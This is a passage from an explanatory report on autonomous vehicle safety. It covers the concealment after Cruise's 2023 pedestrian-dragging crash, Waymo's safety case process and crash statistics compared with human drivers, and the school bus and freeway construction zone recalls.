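They nevertheless decided to play the full video and wait for questions. According to Quinn Emanuel, internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly in three of the meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The company kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after its leaders knew this was untrue.

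On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later, and on 2 November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

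Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead the regulators. It had not interviewed them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

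### Would more miles have helped?

Uber's cars had already driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. At 11.2 miles a lap, that is about 560,000 miles, over which human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.006 deaths. The absence of earlier deaths was therefore almost no evidence that the cars were safe. Earlier crashes also gave little warning, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit Uber's car.

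Uber's operators told the NTSB that during test drives they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber could have learned from those encounters, before the crash, that its software needed to handle such people.

The Cruise fault was much harder to find by driving. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of the fault. At those rates, the roughly five million miles Cruise had driven by then had only a 5% to 39% chance of revealing it. Ruling out such a fault with 95% confidence would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision.

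At the higher rate, the fault would cause about ten injuries per 100 million miles, compared with 77 for human drivers. A fleet could therefore injure fewer people than human drivers do even if its cars sometimes drove off with a person underneath, so good overall statistics could hide the fault.

### A better scenario list

Before the Tempe crash, Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which played jaywalkers. Testing the driving system itself in similar scenarios might have exposed its weakness, but an ordinary dummy might not have been enough. If the software had consistently recognised the dummy as a pedestrian, it could have predicted the crossing and passed the test. The test needed something that was hard for the software to classify, such as a person pushing a bicycle.

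Testers could simulate the hazard in the Cruise crash without imagining the Nissan or the rest of the unusual sequence, which one member of staff called an "insane hypothetical". The recall report describes the hazard more simply, as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. A simulation could start with a person already lying there, and vary the person's position and which parts of the body the sensors could see. It would also have to continue after the impact to show what the car does next.

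### Reviewing the design and auditing the company

An independent design review seems the method most likely to have caught both technical failures. A reviewer of Uber's system could have asked what happened to an object's history when its classification changed, and who was supposed to brake during the one-second delay. That was the operator's job, but the operator had received no alert. The system had been detecting something in the road for more than five seconds, so it did not need to recognise the woman to avoid her.

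In the Cruise case, a reviewer could have asked what information the car needed before moving after a collision. Koopman argues that it needs at least the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be under the car. Cruise's design instead let the car move based on a single inference about the point of impact, made from a partly blocked view. Stopping in traffic is also dangerous, and Cruise had been criticized for cars that blocked streets and emergency crews. The specification needed to state when moving was more dangerous than staying put.

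An audit of Uber would probably not have revealed that the software discarded tracking history, but it could easily have revealed that the company had no safety plan and that nobody regularly checked whether operators watched the road. Regular checks might have prevented the death, even with the software unchanged.

An auditor would have found Cruise harder to judge from its paperwork than Uber. Cruise had a safety management system, which Uber lacked and which the 2026 UN regulation subjects to audit. It also had a written plan for responding to serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it on the night of the crash as "too manually intensive". An auditor would have needed to watch staff rehearse the plan to discover this problem.

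Cruise's handling of the crash also affected the safety of its other cars. The afternoon after the crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided to keep the cars running. The cars drove for another three weeks with the same fault, while regulators lacked a clear account of it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is meant to prevent such gaps in regulators' knowledge through duties of candour and no-blame investigations.

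## Waymo's safety case: the argument for removing the driver

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses a safety case to justify sending out cars with nobody at the wheel. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It puts the company's reasoning in writing, which reviewers need in order to question it. Several dangerous industries use safety cases, and Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

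### A safety case for one crossing

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, build a case from claims about the system, factual evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims.

Suppose a company wants to claim that its car yields to pedestrians at unsignalled crossings. That claim is too vague to test, so the company instead claims that, within its ODD, the car fails to yield at most three times per 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian at such a crossing. It then splits this claim into three smaller ones.

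1. The car fails to detect the pedestrian in time at most once in 100,000 encounters. The evidence is 300,000 encounters recorded on the road, in which it missed nobody.
2. Having detected the pedestrian, the car fails to decide to stop at most once in 100,000 encounters. The evidence is 300,000 simulated encounters without such a failure.
3. Having decided to stop, the car fails to do so at most once in 100,000 encounters. The evidence is track tests and the failure records of its two braking systems.

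The three rates add up to the rate in the main claim. No failures in 300,000 encounters would support a failure rate of at most one in 100,000, with 95% confidence. RAND used the same rule to calculate its figure of 275 million miles.

Splitting the claim needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. Here the side claim is that the car can fail to yield only if detection, decision or braking fails. Unless "decide to stop" includes predicting the pedestrian's path, the case leaves out the step at which Uber's software failed in Tempe.

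If the analysts found the 300,000 encounters by searching the car's own logs for pedestrians near crossings, the logs would omit anyone the car never detected. The analysts would then have found no complete misses, however many there were. The test result would still be true, but it would no longer support the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues call a fact like this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the car driving past a woman on a crossing.

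To answer the defeater, the company could pay people to look for pedestrians in a random sample of raw footage. If they found 3,000 encounters and the car had missed nobody, the evidence would support a rate of about one miss in 1,000 encounters, which is a hundred times weaker than the claim. The company would then have to check much more footage or weaken its claim.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. The writers attach each defeater to the reasoning it threatens and add claims and evidence until they have answered it. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops at which outside specialists looked for defeaters in the templates. Bringing in outsiders seems wise, since people who write a case have a reason to stop looking early.

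### Hardware, behaviour and operations

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo decides that a car is ready. By then, Waymo's cars had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver. Human drivers would cause about 0.06 reported injuries over 74,000 miles, so the driverless record showed almost nothing about the cars' safety, and Waymo had to base its decision to remove the driver on predictions.

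Webb and colleagues divide the system into three layers. The hardware layer includes the vehicle, its sensors and its computers. Waymo requires duplicate steering and braking actuators, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Conventional engineering works well for this layer because engineers can write requirements for a brake and test it against them.

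The behaviour layer is the driving software. Waymo judges it on avoiding crashes, completing trips and obeying traffic rules, using scenario tests and what it calls simulated deployments. In one kind of simulated deployment, the new software drives through recorded traffic. In the other, it drives a real car with a person ready to take over, and engineers simulate what would have happened if that person had not intervened. This gives engineers more information than counting takeovers, but it also requires modelling how everyone nearby would have reacted, which Webb and colleagues acknowledge involves considerable uncertainty.

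The operations layer covers running the fleet, including remote assistants, incident response and on-call engineers who can take some or all of the cars off the road. Remote assistants can respond to a car's requests for information but cannot drive it.

Waymo holds a readiness review before it releases new software, makes a major hardware change, removes the human operator or significantly expands the ODD. Senior staff weigh the results from all three layers, and the company delays the release if they are not satisfied.

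### The 2023 case and confirmation bias

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's argument for why passing its evaluations should make a car safe, which a list of methods does not explain. The paper defines a class of hazard for each of the three layers: architectural hazards, such as a sensor's blind spot; behavioural hazards, such as driving too close to a cyclist; and hazards of running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. Each method of evaluation has an acceptance criterion, which tests whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

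Every criterion then needs two supporting claims, that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. For the crossing, the company would have to explain why three failures in 100,000 are tolerable and how it counted them.

To look for gaps in the behavioural criteria, Waymo maps them along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car started the conflict or responded to it
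- whether the criterion tests obeying rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion judges single events or overall rates

Waymo's collision avoidance tests, for example, cover conflicts that other road users start while the car is working normally, so other methods have to cover conflicts that the car starts itself.

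Such a map can reveal an empty region only among the dimensions that somebody chose. Cruise's car did its worst damage after the collision, when conflict avoidance and collision avoidance no longer applied and only rule-following was left on Waymo's map. Waymo may well have tested what its cars do after a crash, but the map would not have made the need for those tests obvious.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence in its favour. For example, after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. The inquiry also found that a general belief that the Nimrod was safe, after decades of flying, had undermined work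 on the safety case.

Waymo has taken several precautions against this bias. Its template has a column for the limitations of each argument and another for counter-arguments. The people who write the case did not develop the methods they are defending, and a further internal reviewer checks it for bias.

These precautions help, but the counter-argument column is for alternatives that Waymo has rejected, along with its reasons. An unresolved doubt would have to go under limitations, whereas in Assurance 2.0 it stays attached to the claim it threatens. Waymo was also still developing its formal case in 2023, when its driverless cars were already carrying passengers in Arizona and California. Basing the case on existing practice helps to keep it accurate, but the people writing it were defending a decision that Waymo had already made.

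### Twelve criteria and a Safety Board

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and met the resulting requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
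| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
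| Rules of the road | Compliance in scenarios and in ordinary driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios likely to injure someone badly, and how often new ones appear |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether teams resolve the remaining significant risks on time |
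| Field safety | Whether monitoring after release finds new dangers and leads to action |

Three tiers within Waymo review each release. Each method has an owner, who reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders studies the reports and makes a recommendation to the Safety Board, which decides. In 2020 the board's members were executives from safety, engineering and product. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result.

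The board also decides how to release the software. It can leave dense fog out of the ODD, give the new version to part of the fleet first, or limit the miles driven in each city. A mileage limit caps the harm a wrong prediction can cause. If a version that seemed safe injured people as often as human drivers do, a limit of one million miles would keep the expected number of injuries below one.

Failing one of the twelve criteria does not automatically block a release. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom amounts to unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked releases. Waymo can therefore use judgement, but an outsider who knew only that a release had failed one criterion could not tell whether Waymo should have stopped it.

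### Published methods, unpublished results

Waymo has published the wording of its criteria, the structure of its case and the duties of each tier. It has also published papers on some of its methods, including the one used in its collision tests to model a driver who is sober and always watching the conflict. The 2023 paper, presented as a methods paper, includes none of the completed arguments. The 2025 paper gives no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure.

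Without the targets, nobody outside the company can tell how demanding the criteria are. Two companies could publish the same table of twelve criteria even if one required half the human rate of injury crashes and the other accepted slightly more than the human rate.

Some of Waymo's other claims may be true, but readers cannot check them. Webb and colleagues describe the company's performance criteria as conservative and its scenarios as representative, but they also call the specific scenarios and metrics proprietary. Crash data from after release are easier to check, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presents them as the test of whether the company's predictions came true.

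### Confidence without a score

Even a reader with all the evidence would struggle to judge how strong the whole argument is. If the company has 95% confidence in each of the three claims about the crossing, its confidence that all of them hold could be as low as 85%, because the doubts may not overlap. If it had 99% confidence in each of 100 claims, and the doubts were independent, its confidence that all of them hold would be 37%. In practice the doubts are related and several pieces of evidence may support the same claim, so neither calculation describes a real case well.

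Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up all the different risks of a driverless car in one calculation, so Waymo combines its twelve results qualitatively. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise regard calculating confidence as a research topic. They expect that in many situations assessors will answer the defeaters until none seems significant, then call the confidence "adequate". Two careful assessors could reach different verdicts on the same case without either making an identifiable mistake.

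Conservative Bayesian inference from road-test data needs a prior confidence, and a safety case is the natural source for it. But an argument that supports only the word "adequate" cannot establish whether that prior should be 90% or 80%.

Favarò and colleagues themselves warned in 2023 that good arguments do not imply a good driving system. Polished arguments are also getting easier to produce. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites attempts to have language models write safety cases, including one for Baidu's Apollo driving system.

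### Arguing about a learned component

A neural network detects the pedestrian at the crossing, and the network has no complete specification. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component.

AMLAS has six stages, and each one produces its own argument and evidence. For the crossing, they might run as follows.

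1. The developer works out what the network must contribute to stopping the car.
2. The developer turns this into measurable requirements, such as detecting a pedestrian 50 metres away in nine camera frames out of ten, in rain as well as sunshine.
3. The developer argues that the pictures are relevant to the ODD, cover it adequately, include a suitable balance of cases and have accurate labels.
4. The developer justifies the choice of model and the way it was trained.
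5. Testers check the finished network on pictures that its developers did not use.
6. The developer shows that the network still meets its requirements in the car, with the real cameras and computer.

AMLAS makes the missing specification easier to handle by describing what the pictures must cover instead of defining a pedestrian. But someone who never thinks of a person pushing a bicycle may leave that case out of both the training and test pictures. The network would then pass the tests, and the gap would show up only if a reviewer questioned the argument about the data.

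ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), brings similar ideas into the car industry's standards and works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Makers following it set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data throughout the component's life, analyse how its errors could cause harm, assemble an assurance argument and keep checking the component in service. They still have to decide what error rate is acceptable and defend that choice.

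### UL 4600 and the choice of assessor

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, helps companies avoid omissions by listing topics that a safety case must address, including easily overlooked ones such as recharging, towing and maintenance. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, produced it with the engineering firm Edge Case Research. The standard does not prescribe a design method or set a minimum safety level for the car, so a company can address every item and still choose a weak safety target.

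The standard also calls for independent assessment, but the company that commissions an assessment normally chooses and pays the assessor, who may hope to be hired again. Edge Case spent three months reviewing the safety case of Aurora, a maker of driverless lorries, partly against UL 4600. It looked at the overall structure and a sample of the evidence, and its verdict was favourable. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora said he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings. Even if that is true, a sceptic would prefer an assessor without that connection.

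Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited how it manages its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and an international standard for assurance cases. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, but much weaker evidence that its safety targets are strict enough or that its cars meet them.

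Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer cited a recent independent audit in testimony to the US Senate in February 2026. At the time, federal agencies were investigating a Waymo car that had struck a child near a school, and others that had driven past school buses while children were getting on or off. A well-managed safety case can still contain a false claim, so the investigations don't contradict the audit.

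Regulators can ask for more than the public sees, but they might not ask for everything. California's 2026 rules require makers to submit a comprehensive description of their safety case and explain how the evidence supports it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that makers need not submit all the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. The department can request more information about incidents on public roads. The 2026 UN regulation also legally requires a safety case.

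### A defeater on the freeway

UL 4600 also calls for companies to keep testing their claims after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a measurement to a claim and sets a threshold at which the claim fails. For the crossing, the company might count how often the car detects a pedestrian too late to stop comfortably. If this happens more often than the threshold allows, the claim about detection is false, even if the car hasn't hit anyone.

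In May 2026, after incidents involving construction zones, Waymo paused its freeway rides and made corrections. It began restoring the rides in late July. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the California DMV found the cars kept entering active construction zones despite the changes. In November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets as well.

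In safety-case terms, those entries were a rebutting defeater for the claim that the corrections had worked. An indicator such as closed lanes entered per 1,000 construction zones passed could have tested that claim during the gradual return, before anyone was hurt. Waymo may have tracked something similar, but its published criteria do not include the number that would have stopped the rollout. Waymo now has to make this part of its argument again, this time to a regulator, because California will keep its restrictions until the company can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

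## Waymo's record over 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. When Waymo first removed the driver, it had to rely on predictions of how safe the cars would be, which it can now compare with their record. The cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates human drivers would have had in the same places. Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% rarer, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% rarer. Waymo publishes the crash lists and mileage files that outsiders need to repeat the calculation.

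The 95% figure is based on three crashes, compared with 58 expected under the human benchmark. With so few crashes, uncertainty from chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

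| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the benchmark largely determines the percentage reductions. Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark is more than three times as high there. San Francisco accounts for about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided. If the human rate there were half as high, the overall reduction would be 76%.

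### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Data on its own crashes come from reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required from companies running automated vehicles since 2021. For years, companies had to report even the slightest scrape, while people often don't call the police after a minor collision. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment.

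NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury crash rate by about 1.47 to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The number of crashes avoided would fall more sharply, from 841 to about 510. In a post about the same data, Waymo (2026) wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The percentage reduction would have been less vivid but easier to defend. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, and those also fell by 82%, so the correction for under-reporting cannot explain most of the result.

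The benchmark also weights each district's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, so a district with a fifth of the miles gets a fifth of the weight. Dense districts generally have higher crash rates, so this raises the benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly downtown. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the benchmark is too strict.

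The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo's figures are based on its own cars, so the human figures must count vehicles too. American police reports list about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

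Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also omit vehicles that were not hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) gives an example from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV driver tried to go around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The police data also leave out human drivers who cause a crash this way without being hit, but the rule probably still favours Waymo slightly, because most of the mistakes that Understanding AI found in Waymo's serious crashes were of this overcautious kind.

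### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, addressed the reporting problem by shortening the list of automated crashes rather than correcting the human figures (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from all companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash, along with two that had too little detail. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and, ignoring damage to expensive sensors, asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no driver.

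Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Its rate of injury crashes was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

That is almost exactly Waymo's own 82%, but the match is partly luck. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the institute's figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is probably geographic, because the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's cars still have 55% fewer injury crashes in the comparison least favourable to them, which uses Waymo's own rate of 0.67 and the institute's uncorrected human rate of 1.49.

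San Francisco also had a much smaller reduction in all reportable crashes, 35%. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible, and the institute's figures support this. More than half of San Francisco's reported human-driver crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, more plausibly because many minor crashes in San Francisco never reach police records than because crashes there are unusually harmful.

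In Waymo's early record, its crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, it would have been 48% below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there. The early record was also too short to show a benefit for cyclists. Three crashes with cyclists put Waymo's rate 19% above the human rate, with a margin of error from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 for the human benchmark.

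The institute's researchers reached their judgements independently, but Waymo supplied the mileage data and wrote the accounts they read.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types in 828 automated-driving incidents from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' accounts of the incidents into the crash types that NHTSA uses for human drivers.

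Two types of crash made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was less than half the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was between about a fifth and just over half the human share. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the model's errors made the difference look smaller than it was. The federal data provide no direct way to check the model's coding of turning crashes.

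In rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, which suggests that the imbalance is not caused by the cars braking too abruptly. Their estimate came from only 13 crashes, so it does not quite rule out an equal rate. Being hit from behind remains the largest part of Waymo's injury record, with 88 front-to-rear crashes against a benchmark of 169. The improvement is far greater at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles against a benchmark of 404.

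The proportions of different crash types do not measure how often a company's cars crash. If a fleet had twice as many crashes of every type, the proportions would stay the same.

Jang also found problems for anyone using the federal reports. Towing normally indicates a serious crash, but companies tow their cars whenever the automation cannot resume. Counting any tow as serious made reversing crashes look ten times as common as among human drivers, and the excess disappeared when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle. The companies' accounts of crashes also omit important facts. In 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the account never mentioned the airbag, so the language model judged that nobody would have called the police. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's reading of the company's account matched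 this in only seven.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require companies to report mileage by month and place, stop blacking out whole crash accounts, and use the same injury scale as the police. Reading every account by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, the institute's president, says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

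### Newer cars, empty cars and changing software

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, but also cars older than Waymo's, so critics ask how much of the improvement comes from the vehicle. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the improvement, but Waymo had only two injury claims, so the true reduction behind the 90% figure could plausibly be between about 64% and 99%.

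Comparing the cars with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. Public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers are also missing. Teoh and colleagues caution that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a car safe. Robert Sumwalt, a former head of the NTSB, told CBS News (*California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025) that driverless cars should meet a higher standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act addresses this question.

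Empty seats affect the injury comparison more than new cars do. About half of the driverless cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. In Jang's data, someone was hurt in 66% of human crashes but only 28% of driverless ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. If every Waymo car had carried passengers and its crashes had caused injuries at the higher rate, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen from 0.67 to about 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. This estimate is rough because Jang's data include other companies. Airbag deployments are a cleaner check because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

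Putting fewer people at risk may be a real benefit of the service, but that benefit could disappear if empty robotaxis add enough traffic.

The figure of 0.67 also combines many versions of the software. Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) treats each release as an abrupt change in the risk an insurer covers. Insurers use a "credibility weight" to decide how much to rely on a group's own record rather than the average for all groups. Using 116 million miles of Waymo data, Jang calculated weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 for whole cities, and the weight for one software version in one city would be even lower.

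Waymo pools its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. The fleet has grown quickly, and more than a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026, so the pooled figure mostly describes recent software. A Los Angeles Times analysis, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. But a bad release that ran for a few weeks would hardly change the pooled figure.

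### Deaths and fatal crashes

The record is too short to establish whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, that would give only 94.8% confidence that their rate is lower. Reaching 95% would take RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death. At its early 2026 pace, the fleet would have covered the remaining 4 million miles in about a week.

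A single fatal crash can kill several people and involve several vehicles, so counts of deaths, fatal crashes and vehicles in fatal crashes differ. Waymo counts each of its cars in a crash, whoever caused it, so the comparable figure for human drivers is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 4,895 such vehicles over 222 billion miles on non-freeway streets in the areas they studied. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Zero or one fatal crash over that distance would be significantly below this benchmark in statistical terms, but two would not.

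Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal data on automated cars through the end of 2024. Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes since then, saying it has not driven enough miles for a significant result. Its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones and contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. If all three were, Waymo's record would not be clearly better than that of human drivers, who would do as well about 15% of the time.

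Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars don't repeat the fatal mistakes human drivers make, but it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make, such as a Cruise car driving off with a woman underneath it.

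### School buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. NHTSA began an investigation in October, after an incident in Georgia. The Austin school district listed 19 illegal passes, including one moments after a student had crossed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

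The fault affected Waymo's software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*). Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated the cars by 17 November and believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after updates that Waymo had said would solve the problem, and asked the company to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles.

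In November 2026, after the recall, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, Waymo's cars also drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of planned closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

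Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 driving systems. The software update recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, before every car had received the update.

Waymo recorded eight more events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

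The California DMV's ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways took effect on 11 November and covers testing as well as rides. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department as saying the cars were an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo would continue freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

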